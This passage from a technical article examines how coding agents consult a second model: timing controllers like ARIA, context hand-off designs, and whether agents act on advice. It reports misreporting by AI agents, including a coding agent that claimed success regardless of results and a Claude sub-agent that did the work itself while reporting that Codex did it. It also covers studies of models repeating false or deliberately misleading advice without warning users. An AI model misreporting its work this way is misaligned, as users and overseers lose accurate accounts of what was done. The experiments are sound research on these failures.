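The rule works well for a bug that fails every time, but it can easily miss a race condition. Suppose the double claim appears in 1 run in 200, the agent's first two patches are both useless, and it runs the test 50 times after each. A useless patch fails visibly in only 22% of such batches, so the chance that both fail is

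(1 − 0.995⁵⁰)² ≈ 0.05

In the other 95% of cases, the agent sees a clean batch after one of the patches and stops without consulting the oracle. With 598 runs per patch, the rule would trigger about 90% of the time. Under this rule, an agent that tests too little will therefore also ask for help too rarely.

The same gap appears outside debugging. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes a coding agent that carried out tasks in business management software and "almost always reported success", whether or not the result was right. Unlike malformed requests, poor choices and policy violations produced no errors for the agent to react to, so a rule that counts errors would have missed them too.

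Fixed checkpoints avoid this problem because they don't wait for a failure. For agents that consult the advisor too rarely, Anthropic offers a stricter prompt that requires a consultation before the first edit, even if the edit is a single line. Anthropic describes this in the prompt as "a checkpoint, not a difficulty judgment". GitHub's Copilot also uses checkpoints to get a review from a model of another family.

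A prompt with this checkpoint raised Haiku 4.5's pass rate on an internal coding benchmark by about 7.5 points over the default instructions. On 1,266 browsing tasks, a similar prompt lowered accuracy by about 4 points. With Opus, the checkpoint raised pass rates by 7 to 10 points on tasks where the model had been asking for help too rarely. But it also led Opus to ask for help on tasks that needed no planning, and the net effect on a mixed workload was roughly zero. Anthropic advises against using it with Opus by default.

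These checkpoints are still written instructions, so they work only if the model follows them. Developers can force a call on a particular request through a setting in Anthropic's interface, but several newer models, including Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, don't accept that setting when they act as the main agent.

### A controller that learns when to call

Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2026), in *Ask Your Advisor*, built a small separate controller, ARIA, that looks at how the task is going and decides, instead of the main agent, whether to call the second model. Neither language model needs retraining. SWE-Protégé, by contrast, trains the smaller model itself to ask.

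The main agent runs on Gemini 3 Flash at low reasoning effort, and the advisor is Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort. They work within Magentic-One, an agent framework in which an orchestrator plans the task and issues instructions one step at a time. The controller decides whether to consult the advisor before each new instruction, when progress has stalled and the orchestrator is about to replan, and just before the agent delivers its result. It can consult the advisor up to four times per task. The advisor sees the full transcript. If it finds a problem just before delivery, the agent gets one more round to revise its work.

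The controller never reads the transcript. It knows only three facts:

- the position in the task, with four values: the first contact point, the second or third, any later one, or the one before delivery
- the most recent output from running code, with three values: none yet, clean, or containing an error
- whether the agent has already received advice, yes or no

This gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 states, though some can't occur. The controller is a table with two numbers per state, the expected result of consulting and the expected result of not consulting.

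To fill in the table, the controller needs a score for each finished task. The score is success minus a price for each consultation:

G = Y − κN

Here Y is 1 if the agent solved the task and 0 if it didn't, N is the number of consultations, and κ is the penalty for each consultation, measured in solved tasks. On the coding tasks κ was about 0.03, so a task with three consultations scores about 0.91 if solved and −0.09 if not. A consultation is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than about 3 percentage points, which is the condition q₁ − q₀ > c with c set to 0.03.

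The controller learns by Monte Carlo control. It plays through a whole task, choosing at every contact point, and finds out at the end whether the agent succeeded. For each choice, it then records the final result minus the penalty for the consultations from that point on. The number in the table is the average of everything recorded for that state and choice. If consulting before delivery has tended to end in solved tasks, its average rises above the average for not consulting.

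To gather evidence on both options, the controller chose at random 40% of the time at first and 10% later. Training took about 150 attempts at about 50 coding tasks. After training, the table stayed fixed, and the controller always took the option with the higher average.

### What the timing was worth

Sowietzki and colleagues tested the controller on 50 new tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. They repeated the whole test three times and compared it with other ways of timing the calls:

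| Timing of consultations | Consultations per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None (Flash alone) | 0 | 18.0% |
| First contact point only | at most 1 | 24.0% |
| Random | 2.53 | 28.0% |
| Orchestrating model decides | 0.41 | 29.3% |
| Every contact point, up to four calls | at most 4 | 34.0% |
| Fixed heuristic | 2.75 | 41.3% |
| ARIA | 2.78 | 48.0% |
| None (Pro does the whole task) | 0 | 62.0% |

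The heuristic is based on Anthropic's advice to call the advisor near the start, when stuck and before finishing. Random timing, the heuristic and ARIA all used the same advisor and consulted it between 2.5 and 2.8 times per task, so the differences in their results come mainly from timing. ARIA solved 10 more tasks out of 50 than random timing. Its lead over the heuristic is much less certain, because it is only three or four tasks and the results varied by about three points between repetitions.

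Calling at every contact point did worse than the heuristic, probably because the agent often used all four calls before it reached the end. Raising the limit to ten increased the success rate by 20.7 points to 54.7%, well above ARIA's, so more advice did help on these tasks. ARIA's advantage is in choosing when to use a limited number of calls, and it made about half as many as the ten-call version.

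When left to decide when to ask for advice, the orchestrating model asked only 0.41 times per task, and 77% of its requests came in the final third of the work, compared with 47% for ARIA. At every step, it had the advisor on its list of agents and a full account of the task so far. It solved about as many tasks as random timing, which made six times as many calls. The model may have picked good moments to ask, in which case its main fault was asking too rarely. However, the 1.3-point gap between the two methods is too small to settle this, and the advisor joined the work in a slightly different way in each.

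Sowietzki and colleagues trained the controller three times from scratch, which makes it possible to see which choices it learned consistently. This table shows how many of the three versions chose to consult in each state on the coding tasks:

| Position in the task | Latest output | No advice yet | Advice already received |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contact point | none | 0 of 3 | – |
| Second or third | none | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
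| Second or third | clean | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Second or third | error | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Later | none | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Later | clean | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Later | error | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Before delivery | clean | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Before delivery | error | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

No version consulted the stronger model at the start, which is consistent with Anthropic's warning about calls without context. More surprisingly, an error in the middle of the task didn't prompt a first call, while clean output did. An error message may give the agent enough information to continue alone. Clean output can mean that the work is correct or that the agent has missed something, so a stronger model has more to add when the output is clean.

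All three versions consulted the advisor before delivery when the output was clean, and more than half of the controller's calls on the coding tasks came at this stage. During training, a call at that point raised the success rate by an estimated 54 percentage points if the agent had received no earlier advice, though the 95% interval is wide, from 15 to 85 points. This benefit is consistent with an automated review of the failed runs, which attributed 86% of Flash's failures without an advisor mainly to poor checking of the result.

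Part of this benefit may come from the extra round of revision rather than from the advice. An agent that delivers its work without consulting the advisor doesn't get that extra round, and no condition in the study gave Flash a second round without the advisor.

An agent hunting a race condition can write a useless patch that still passes its tests. It is then in the "clean output, about to deliver" state, where ARIA would call the advisor. A rule that counts failed fixes wouldn't, because no test failed.

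### Where the learned timing stops helping

ARIA's advantage over a simple heuristic depends heavily on the kind of work. On 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, which range from system administration to data analysis, both solved 34.7%, though each succeeded in 12 runs where the other failed. Calling the stronger model at every contact point solved 35.3%, and calling it at random times solved 30.7%. On simulated customer service for a telecom company, ARIA reached 93.3%, random timing 85.8%, and the heuristic 83.3%.

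The learned tables also differ between domains. In customer service, 82% of the calls came in the middle of the conversation, and none of the three versions made a first call just before the end. Sowietzki and colleagues suggest that a policy works best when tasks resemble each other and the same situations recur. On Terminal-Bench, where tasks have less in common, the three versions agreed on only 6 of the 17 states in the published table, compared with 10 on the coding tasks. A team that wants its own controller would need to run about 150 tasks with known outcomes, while the heuristic needs no training.

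The researchers tested only one pair of models, which differed widely in ability. Pro solved 62% of the coding tasks alone and Flash 18%, so nearly any well-timed advice could help. Anthropic notes that the benefit of its advisor shrinks as the main agent's model approaches the advisor in ability. With two models of similar strength, q₁ − q₀ would be small at most contact points, and the best policy might be to consult at very few of them. The training tasks also favored consultation, because the researchers kept only those that at least one of the two models had solved alone.

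None of these experiments treated race conditions as a separate category. SWE-bench grades patches by running tests, which favors bugs that reproduce reliably. An intermittent bug would also make ARIA's record of the latest output misleading. If a test fails once and then passes on the next run, the state changes from "error" to "clean", and the controller has no record of the failure. A version for concurrency work could add a fourth fact to the table, such as whether the test has ever both passed and failed on the same code. That would double the number of states to 48, and the controller would need more training runs to cover them.

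## What the second model is told and what it may do

When the main agent asks for help, the second model has only the information in the request and whatever it can look up. Products differ widely in how much they send and what they let the second model do. Some send the entire transcript to a model that has no tools, while others send a few sentences to a complete agent that can rerun the tests and edit the code. A full transcript includes the main agent's mistaken theories as well as its evidence, while a short brief can leave out a fact needed to solve the bug.

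### The full transcript and no tools

In Anthropic's advisor tool, the main agent doesn't write a question. Its tool call has an empty input, and anything it did put there would never reach the advisor. The call settles only the timing, and the server does the rest:

1. The server collects the transcript: the standing instructions, the tool definitions, all earlier messages and tool results, and any text the main agent has already written in the current turn.
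2. It puts all of this into the advisor's prompt as quoted material, under separate instructions that Anthropic wrote. The advisor therefore reads the session as a record of another model's work.
3. The advisor reasons about the problem and writes its advice. It can't open another file or run a test.
4. The server drops the reasoning and adds the advice to the main agent's transcript.
5. The main agent carries on within the same request.

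In Anthropic's sample call, a user asks for a concurrent worker pool in Go that shuts down cleanly. The advisor recommends coordinating the workers through channels, Go's message queues. It identifies finishing the jobs already in progress as the tricky part, and recommends closing the input channel first and then waiting for the workers.

The main agent can still ask the advisor a specific question by writing it just before the call, because the advisor receives that text. Under Anthropic's suggested prompt, an agent whose evidence contradicts the advice should call again and ask which constraint decides the matter. Users can address the advisor too. A line in the user's message such as "Advisor: please keep your guidance under 80 words" works much more reliably than a description of how the advisor should behave.

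On a second call, the advisor gets the same prompt plus the newer part of the session, which includes its earlier advice and what the main agent did with it. It still can't look anything up, which is why Anthropic tells the main agent to find and read the relevant files before the first call. If the main agent never opened the file that contains the race condition, the advisor has to guess what is in it.

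Sowietzki and colleagues gave their advisor the same kind of input. Their orchestrator includes the advice in its next instruction to the agent that does the work.

### A written brief and read-only tools

Amp's sub-agents start with the instructions and context the main agent gives them, not the conversation so far. The oracle can then investigate for itself, but it never edits files. It passes searches to two helpers. The finder searches the user's code and returns files and line ranges. The librarian copies outside repositories into a temporary folder and explains their code and history, which could help if a race condition depends on how a library does its locking. The main agent receives only the final answer.

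By late 2026 Amp had merged the oracle's role into its general-purpose sub-agent, which runs on the same model as the main agent. Users who want the oracle to run on a different model have to install it as a plugin and choose the model there.

The oracle in Oh My OpenCode works similarly. Its instructions require it to use all the material in the brief before it uses a tool. Its answer must open with a conclusion of two or three sentences, followed by at most seven numbered steps and an estimate of the effort.

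To make an agent read-only, the program has to withhold every tool that can write, and it is easy to miss one. An earlier version of Oh My OpenCode withheld the tools for writing and editing files but not the one for applying patches, so its "read-only" oracle could still change code. The developers have since fixed this. The oracle still has a shell, which can also change files, though it is supposed to use the shell only for commands that read, such as searching the version history.

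When the bug is a race condition, even a harmless edit by the oracle can invalidate the main agent's measurements. Suppose the main agent has measured 3 failures in 600 runs and the oracle then adds a log line, which shifts the timing. The old failure rate no longer applies to the code on disk. If the main agent has no record of the edit, it will compare its next patch with the wrong baseline.

### One bundle of files, sent once

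A separate open-source tool, also named Oracle, runs from the command line and sends everything in one go. *Oracle (CLI)*, a guide written for agents that use it, describes the usual procedure:

1. The agent writes a prompt and selects files, aiming for under about 196,000 tokens in total.
2. It previews the bundle without sending it, to see which files take up the most room.
3. The tool submits the bundle to a slow, capable model. The guide's default is GPT-5.5 Pro, which the tool reaches by operating ChatGPT in a browser.
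4. The agent waits between about ten minutes and an hour. If the connection drops, it reattaches to the saved session and does not submit the bundle again.
5. The answer comes back as text, and the agent checks it against the code and the tests.

The second model can't fetch a file that the agent forgot, and by default it remembers nothing from one run to the next, so a missing file can add another hour. The guide nevertheless recommends a small bundle, the "fewest files that still contain the truth", and warns against including passwords and keys. For the job-claiming bug, the bundle should contain the file with `claim`, the test, and any other file that touches `job.owner`. An agent with a wrong theory about the bug may well choose the wrong files, so the theory can affect the bundle even if the prompt never mentions it.

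The second model's answer describes the code as it was when the agent sent it. If the agent keeps trying fixes during the long wait, it may get back a correct diagnosis of a version that no longer exists. The agent could first save a copy of the code it sent, or spend the hour on something that doesn't change the code, such as measuring the failure rate more precisely.

### Another company's agent, with permission to edit

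In March 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets Claude Code call Codex. *Introducing Codex Plugin for Claude Code* lists three uses: an ordinary code review, a more skeptical "adversarial" review, and handing work over to Codex. The plugin runs the copy of Codex already on the user's machine, with the user's existing login, settings and tools, so Codex can search the repository, run the tests and change the code.

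A small Claude sub-agent called rescue sits between the two. Its instructions, in OpenAI's *Codex-plugin-cc codex-cli-runtime*, describe it as "a forwarder, not an orchestrator". A call goes like this:

1. Claude Code's main agent starts the rescue sub-agent with a request.
2. The sub-agent may rewrite the request as a tighter prompt for Codex. It may not read the repository, work on the problem or add any analysis.
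3. It runs a single command that starts Codex. By default Codex may edit files, unless the user asks for read-only access or wants only a review, a diagnosis or research.
4. Codex works on the task in its own loop.
5. The sub-agent returns Codex's output exactly as it came, without a summary. If Codex can't start, it returns nothing.

These rules are meant to keep Claude's own opinion out of Codex's answer, but they are only instructions, and the model doesn't always follow them. *Three ways to call Codex from Claude Code* describes a reported fault that occurs when the sub-agent lacks permission to use the shell, which it needs to start Codex. The sub-agent reads the files itself, writes its own analysis and reports that Codex did the work. The user then has two opinions from Claude but believes that one came from another company's model.

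Codex gets the request but not Claude's transcript. It also finds whatever the main agent left in the repository, including half-finished patches and extra log lines, but isn't told why they are there. *codex dispatch*, a guide to delegating work to Codex, calls the rescue sub-agent "a pipe by design" and recommends it for quick requests that need little background. If earlier decisions in the session matter, the guide recommends that the main agent write the prompt itself.

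A user can also ask Codex for a read-only diagnosis first, then resume the same session and ask it to apply the fix. This seems safer for a race condition. During the diagnosis, Codex can run the existing test hundreds of times without changing the source, provided its read-only setting lets the test write temporary files. After Codex edits any files, the main agent needs to reread them, since its transcript still contains the old versions.

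Developers had already been connecting the two agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a program to offer tools to an agent. The command `codex mcp-server` gave Claude Code two tools, according to OpenAI's guide *Use Codex with the Agents SDK*. The `codex` tool started a session from a written prompt, and `codex-reply` continued it. The main agent could set the access level for each session: read-only, permission to write inside the project folder, or no restrictions.

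In *Why Not Both?*, Tramel (2026) used this setup to review a search program that Claude had written. Claude started three read-only Codex sessions at once, each with a brief of a few sentences that named the file and asked for one kind of problem. They returned 18 findings in under a minute. One was a real bug that Claude had missed over a week of work, where the search index kept a file's old entry after the file moved out of the folder. Claude then turned the findings into a list of fixes and sent it to a new session with write access.

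OpenAI deprecated the command on 24 August 2026, according to *From codex mcp-server to App Server and Codex Plugin* (2026), and now points Claude Code users to the plugin. The plugin relies on the Codex App Server, an interface OpenAI first built for its own products. OpenAI says it had tried MCP for its code editor extension but found it hard to adapt. The extension had to show Codex's progress and edits as they happened, which required more than a simple exchange of request and response.

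### How the designs handle a misleading patch

Suppose the main agent has written the faulty patch for the job-claiming bug, which locks the check and the claim separately. The race detector is silent, but the test still fails about once in 200 runs. The main agent now believes that some other function writes to `job.owner` without the lock. No such function exists. The second model's chances depend on which parts of this it can see:

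| Design | The patched code | The failure counts | The wrong theory | Can it rerun the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript, no tools | Included | Included | Included | No |
| Brief and read-only tools | If it opens the file | If the brief gives them | If the brief gives it | Only if it has a shell |
| Bundle of files | If the agent attached the file | If the prompt gives them | If the prompt gives it | No |
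| Complete agent | If it opens the file | If the request gives them, or by measuring again | If the request gives it | Yes |

The advisor has everything it needs here, as long as the theory doesn't mislead it. The other designs depend on how the main agent describes its patch. "I put a lock around `job.owner`" is a natural summary and true in a sense, but it leaves out the gap between the two locked sections. A second model that accepts the summary will probably look for the bug elsewhere.

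*AppSci-Bench* (2026) examines this kind of loss in a system whose orchestrator delegates coding to a sub-agent. Each call starts a new conversation that contains only what the orchestrator writes. Its general instructions were to include relevant context, with no requirement to copy the names of the program's input and output fields exactly. The paper concludes that "a paraphrase that drops a field name cannot be recovered". The benchmark tracks these names because checking whether they appear in the code is an easy way to measure the loss.

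The benchmark sorts these failures into three types. In a hand-off loss, the orchestrator had the name but didn't pass it on. In an elicitation gap, the orchestrator never obtained the name. In an implementation error, the sub-agent had the name but wrote incorrect code.

In debugging, hand-off losses and elicitation gaps need different remedies. Sending the full transcript prevents most hand-off losses, although a long session may already have lost details when the agent compacted it. It doesn't help with an elicitation gap. In Pinto's deadlock incident, a complete copy of the session would still have contained only half of the deadlock report. An agent that can run the program might get the missing evidence, but only if the failure also happens outside production.

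### A bad brief and a good one

This brief for the job-claiming bug is short and sounds reasonable:

```text
TestEachJobRunsOnce is flaky. There was a data race on job.owner, so I put
a mutex around it. The race detector is clean now, but the test still fails
occasionally. Something else must be writing to job.owner without the lock.
Can you find where?
```

The brief's question has no useful answer. A second model with search tools could list every write to `job.owner`, confirm that they all happen under the lock, and report that it found nothing wrong. A more independent model might open `claim` and notice the gap, but the brief gives it little reason to look there. A model that receives only the brief can't see the locks. "Occasionally" is also too vague for the second model to work out how many passing runs would be good evidence of a fix.

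A better brief takes the main agent perhaps another minute to write:

```text
Question: with the current code, which order of steps lets two workers run
the same job? What is the smallest change that rules that order out?
Diagnosis only. Do not edit files.
```

Project: Go, one process, 8 workers sharing one job list.
Code: pool/claim.go. Test: TestEachJobRunsOnce in pool/claim_test.go.
Run: go test -run TestEachJobRunsOnce -count=600 ./pool

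The original code failed 3 times in 600 runs, each time with a message like "job 17 ran 2 times, want 1", and the race detector reported `job.owner`. The current code failed 4 times in 600 runs with the same message, but the race detector reports nothing.

Tried:
1. A 1 ms sleep before the check. 50 passes, then a failure. Removed.
2. A lock for each access to job.owner. This is the current code:

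    job.mu.Lock()
    free := job.owner == ""
    job.mu.Unlock()
    if free {
        job.mu.Lock()
        job.owner = worker
        job.mu.Unlock()
        run(job)
    }

Not known: the order in which the two workers ran. Nothing logs it.
Guess, not confirmed: another function writes job.owner without the lock.

Keep: the signature of claim().
```

The code matters most, because a capable model can find the bug from those nine lines even if the rest of the brief is wrong. The failure counts show that the second patch made no visible difference, and they give the main agent a baseline for the next patch. The detail "one process" matters because a lock of this kind works only within a single process. If the workers ran in several processes, the correct patch would have to be different, for example a database statement that checks and claims in one step.

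The brief still includes the theory, as a guess near the end, though leaving it out would also be reasonable. The bad brief is harmful because it presents the theory as a fact and its question depends on that theory being true.

Most of these items are on the checklist in *Oracle (CLI)*, which warns that the model starts with "zero project knowledge". The checklist includes the build and test commands, where things are in the project, the exact question, earlier attempts, the verbatim error text, the constraints and the desired form of answer. It omits failure rates, which an agent debugging a race condition should add.

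### Inherited or fresh context

Some developers prefer to tell the second model less. In *Orchestrating Claude Code & Codex Agents* (2026), Letta, whose own coding agent keeps a memory between sessions, recommends asking Codex or Claude Code to criticize a plan without showing it the session that produced the plan. Letta argues that a reviewer that hasn't seen the session is less likely to be anchored by the assumptions behind the plan. For delegated work, however, Letta wants the main agent to pass on the relevant files and preferences, as if briefing "a brilliant new hire starting today".

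In Tramel's review, the Codex sessions found a bug that Claude had missed for a week, which is consistent with the case for starting the second model fresh. Tramel credits the different model. But the sessions also started without Claude's earlier assumptions, and Tramel doesn't report giving the same three briefs to a new Claude session, so the example doesn't show whether the different model or the fresh start explains the result.

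The best measurements come from KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, who studied what happens when one coding agent takes over another's unfinished work. An agent running on the open model Qwen started 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. KC and Budathoki stopped it at up to three points in each task: after its first edit, after its first test result, and after its first edit following a failed test. This gave 181 interrupted tasks. For each one, a new agent got the original task and the repository as it stood, along with one of four accounts of the earlier work:

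- **Repository only.** No account at all.
- **Raw trace.** The first agent's full log of commands, output, edits and failed attempts.
- **Summary notes.** A free-form summary written by the first agent.
- **Structured notes.** A form with fixed fields, such as the files changed, the test evidence, what remained uncertain, and how to verify the result.

They repeated this with three models as the new agent. The table shows the share of tasks solved and the median number of events, where each action by the model and each tool result counts as one:

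| Account of earlier work | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository only | 46.4%, 99 events | 42.5%, 49 events | 34.3%, 175 events |
| Raw trace | 52.5%, 41 events | 49.2%, 21 events | 49.2%, 73 events |
| Summary notes | 51.4%, 53 events | 44.2%, 33 events | 43.6%, 123 events |
| Structured notes | 50.8%, 55 events | 43.6%, 39 events | 44.8%, 125 events |

Knowing the history saved the new agents a lot of work. With the raw trace, they needed less than half as many events. The trace lengthened the first prompt to a median of 87,000 characters, compared with about 10,000 for either kind of notes, but it still cut total input tokens by at least half because the agents spent fewer rounds rediscovering things.

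The effect on the share of tasks solved is less certain. The raw trace raised that share by 6 to 15 percentage points, while the gains from notes were statistically significant only for Devstral. These results include 61 interrupted tasks that the first agent had already solved, where the new agent only had to avoid breaking anything. On the 110 unsolved tasks, the new agents solved 14% to 24% with the repository alone and 24% to 28% with the most helpful account.

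KC and Budathoki found large gains from inherited context after a failed fix, which is where it should have done the most harm if it mainly spread mistaken theories. The best account raised the success rate by 12.9 points for Qwen and 19.4 for Devstral. Only 31 tasks reached this point, so the gains amount to about four and six more tasks solved. Still, a main agent that consults a second model after a failed fix is in much the same position, so these results favor sending the history.

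The prompts may have helped because they presented the earlier work as historical evidence, not as fact, and included an instruction to check the repository before relying on it. Anthropic's server similarly passes the transcript to the advisor as quoted material. A main agent that writes its own brief can do the same by labeling its guesses.

*SWE Context Bench* (2026), however, which tests whether coding agents can learn from records of earlier work, found raw logs too long and noisy to reuse directly. Precise summaries worked better. For one bug in the web framework Django, a memory tool called Mem0 recorded only that limiting the choices in a form field could produce duplicates. Another tool, LangMem, also recorded that the duplicates came from a database join returning several rows for the same object. *SWE Context Bench* attributes better results to this kind of detail.

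The two findings are compatible if the logs in *SWE Context Bench* come from other bugs, which makes most of their detail irrelevant. In a consultation, the log comes from the bug the agent is trying to fix. A main agent that is still stuck can't name the cause in its summary, so it has to rely on exact evidence such as the code, the error text and the counts.

Neither experiment tests a consultation directly. KC and Budathoki's new agents took over the whole job and could run tests, whereas an advisor without tools can't check anything it reads. Their models were also fairly small and similar in size, and their bugs came from a benchmark that needs tests with reliable results. Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would send the same stuck session to the same second model in three forms: the full transcript, the transcript with the main agent's theories removed, and a brief.

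## Whether the agent follows the advice

A consultation only adds text to the main agent's transcript. Even if the second model works out that the code must hold the lock across both the check and the claim, the bug remains until the main agent edits the file. The main agent can ignore sound advice, or accept wrong advice on a task it would have solved alone.

Both mistakes reduce q₁ − q₀, the gain in the chance of success from a call:

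q₁ − q₀ = (1 − q₀) × s × f − q₀ × w × g

Here s is the chance that the advice would rescue a task the agent would otherwise fail, and f is the chance that the agent acts on it. On tasks the agent would have solved anyway, w is the chance that the advice is wrong and damaging, and g is the chance that the agent accepts it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that s is 50%, f is 60%, w is 10% and g is 30%:

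| Agent's success rate alone | Gain from a call | Gain if it acts on 90% of sound advice | Gain if it rejects all wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 points | 31 points | 21 points |
| 80% | 3.6 points | 6.6 points | 6.0 points |

A weak agent with a good advisor loses far more tasks by ignoring correct advice than by following wrong advice. A strong agent loses about as many either way, because it can solve more tasks on its own and wrong advice can make it fail them.

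### Sound advice that changes nothing

Sowietzki and colleagues examined the runs that still failed after ARIA, their learned controller, had chosen when to consult. They sorted the failures using a taxonomy from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which studied seven multi-agent systems on over 200 tasks with the help of six expert annotators. The taxonomy lists 14 kinds of failure in three groups: flaws in system design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. Ignoring another agent's input belongs to the second group.

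Each failed run received one main cause. On the coding tasks, the shares were:

| Timing of consultations | Failures mainly from poor checking | Failures mainly from ignored advice |
|---|---|---|
| None (Flash alone) | 86% | – |
| Orchestrating model decides | 83% | 0% |
| Random | 68% | 16% |
| Fixed heuristic | 46% | 47% |
| ARIA | 34% | 58% |

Well-timed advice prevented many of the failures caused by poor checking. Most of the failures that remained happened mainly because the agent ignored the advice. The share of remaining failures with this main cause reached 71% when the agent could call the stronger model up to ten times per task, at every contact point.

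Of the 150 runs in each row, roughly 16 failed mainly because of ignored advice under random timing, 41 under the heuristic and 45 under ARIA, although all three made a similar number of calls. The rise in the share of failures caused by ignored advice is therefore not just the result of other failures disappearing. It is probably because the heuristic and ARIA often consult just before delivery, when Flash ignored advice most often (36–40% of the time). By then Flash had a finished patch, often with clean output, and following the advice meant reopening work that looked done. In the customer service tasks, where most of ARIA's calls came mid-conversation, the rate stayed below 7%, though the different kind of work may also explain this.

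When the orchestrating model decided for itself when to ask for advice, ignoring that advice was never the main cause of failure. This is only weak evidence that agents follow the advice they request, because the model asked just 0.41 times per task and so had little advice to ignore.

Gemini 3.1 Pro assigned these labels and also gave the advice, so it might be biased toward judging its own advice correct and Flash at fault. The researchers checked 40 runs by hand and agreed with its choice of main cause in 35. Agreement was lowest for ARIA, at 7 runs out of 10, so the 58% is a rough figure. The check did rule out the possibility that the advice failed to reach Flash. In every sampled run where the last consultation had flagged a problem, Flash received relevant advice, changed nothing and declared the task done.

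Some of the advice that Flash didn't follow was probably wrong, insufficient, or too hard for Flash to carry out. If following the advice had solved all 45 of those runs, ARIA's success rate would have been 78%, well above the 62% that Pro achieved when it did the whole job.

Ignored input made up 1.9% of failures in the systems that Cemri and colleagues studied, compared with 17.3% across all of the ETH experiments. Agents in a system built around advice have more opportunities to ignore it, and Sowietzki and colleagues point out that the mix of failures depends on how much the agents communicate.

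### Anthropic's instructions for weighing advice

The prompt that Anthropic suggests for coding agents includes two short paragraphs on what to do with an answer. They contain four instructions:

1. The agent should give the advice "serious weight". This guards against the failure in ARIA's runs, where advice arrived and nothing happened.
2. It should adapt if a recommended step fails in practice, or if a primary source, such as the file itself, contradicts a specific claim. This guards against blind obedience.
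3. It shouldn't treat a passing test of its own as a refutation. The prompt explains that such a pass shows only that the test doesn't check what the advice is about. This guards against dismissing a warning because the tests are green.
4. If it has already found evidence pointing the other way, it shouldn't silently switch to the advisor's view. It should put the conflict to the advisor in another call, because the advisor saw the evidence but may have given it too little weight. This guards against throwing away a correct finding out of deference.

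The third instruction fits the job-claiming bug well. Suppose the agent has locked the check and the claim separately, and the advisor recommends holding one lock across both. The patch has passed 50 runs, and the race detector has reported nothing. Neither result is evidence against the advice, because a useless patch usually passes 50 runs and the detector can't catch this kind of race.

An instruction never to count a passing test against the advice goes too far if taken literally, because a test can check exactly what the advice is about. If the advisor says a particular ordering of operations should break the patch, and a controlled scheduler forces that ordering without a failure, the result is evidence against the advice. An agent that disregards such results loses one of its better defenses against a mistaken advisor.

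The fourth instruction is also weak for race conditions. Anthropic's advisor has no tools, so a second call only produces another opinion on the same evidence. If the dispute is over which ordering occurred, taking another measurement would usually do more to settle it than calling the advisor again.

Anthropic reports pass rates for longer prompts that include these instructions, but not for the instructions alone, so their effect is unknown. Developers may also struggle to measure it, because the newest Opus model, when used as the advisor, returns encrypted advice that only the main agent's model can read. A team that wants to count how often its agent ignores advice needs an advisor that returns plain text, such as Opus 4.8.

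### Training the model to use advice

A more drastic remedy is to retrain the main agent's model. SWE-Protégé, by Kon and colleagues (2026), trains a small software engineering agent to recognize when it needs an expert and to act on the guidance. ARIA leaves both models as they are, so it can improve the timing of advice but cannot control what Flash does with it. Ignored advice was ARIA's biggest remaining problem, so it makes sense to train both skills together.

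A model trained to act on guidance may also act on bad guidance. Training models to resist bad information has proved difficult. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tried several standard methods for teaching three open-weight models to resist false search results. The most consistent method trained a model on pairs of responses, favoring the one that resisted. It lowered the rate at which the models repeated false results by at most 4.7 percentage points, and the model with that largest reduction also became slightly less accurate when the results were true. Training on successful examples instead made all three models less accurate with true results.

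### Wrong advice that the agent accepts

In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues measured how often agents repeat false information from their tools, one of which was another language model. An agent had to summarize three documents, and a sub-agent gave it a short summary of each. The researchers replaced one central claim in each summary with a false one. For example, a summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind current language models, said the Transformer relied on convolution instead of attention.

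On average, the 14 models repeated the sub-agent's false claim 40.1% of the time, and 26.8% of the time on items they got right without the sub-agent. The main agents received no source text, so they could check the claim only against what they already knew. A coding agent has an advantage because it can open the file and check the claim against the code.

Spotting an error didn't always stop a model from repeating it. In another part of the experiment, the tool ran code for arithmetic problems, and the researchers altered the printed results. Two Qwen reasoning models noted a conflict in 88–96% of the runs where they went on to give the false answer. In 64–73% of those runs, they had written the correct value in their reasoning. Across the search and arithmetic tests, only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated false content included a warning to the user.

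*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a consultation by giving agents an advisor. In the coding task, an agent had to choose among four pull requests, or proposed code changes. One fixed a security hole, and the others only appeared to fix it or added new holes. The advisor, GPT-5, had the right answer and was instructed to help in some runs and to mislead in others.

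Good advice brought nearly all of the six models to a perfect or near-perfect score on the coding task. Misleading advice lowered success by an average of 26 points, though Claude Opus 4.8 lost only 10 points, or one task out of ten. The losses were about twice as large in the other two tasks, choosing safe websites and avoiding scam listings.

The researchers also asked the models to rate the advised action from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal). On average, every model gave misleading advice a negative score and good advice a positive one. The models could often tell good advice from bad when asked to rate it, but still followed bad advice when they had to act. This resembles the Qwen models that wrote down the right number but reported the wrong one.

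A set of experiments at Google DeepMind used real software bugs. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *XYEval*, had a model look at the correct patch for each SWE-bench task and then write a plausible wrong suggestion, such as a diagnosis that blamed the wrong file. The suggestion appeared in the task as the user's opinion, along the lines of "I think the issue is in...". The agents could read the code and run commands, so they could have checked it. Their scores on SWE-bench Verified still fell:

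| Model | Original score | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.0% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.8% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.0% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.2% | 68.8% |

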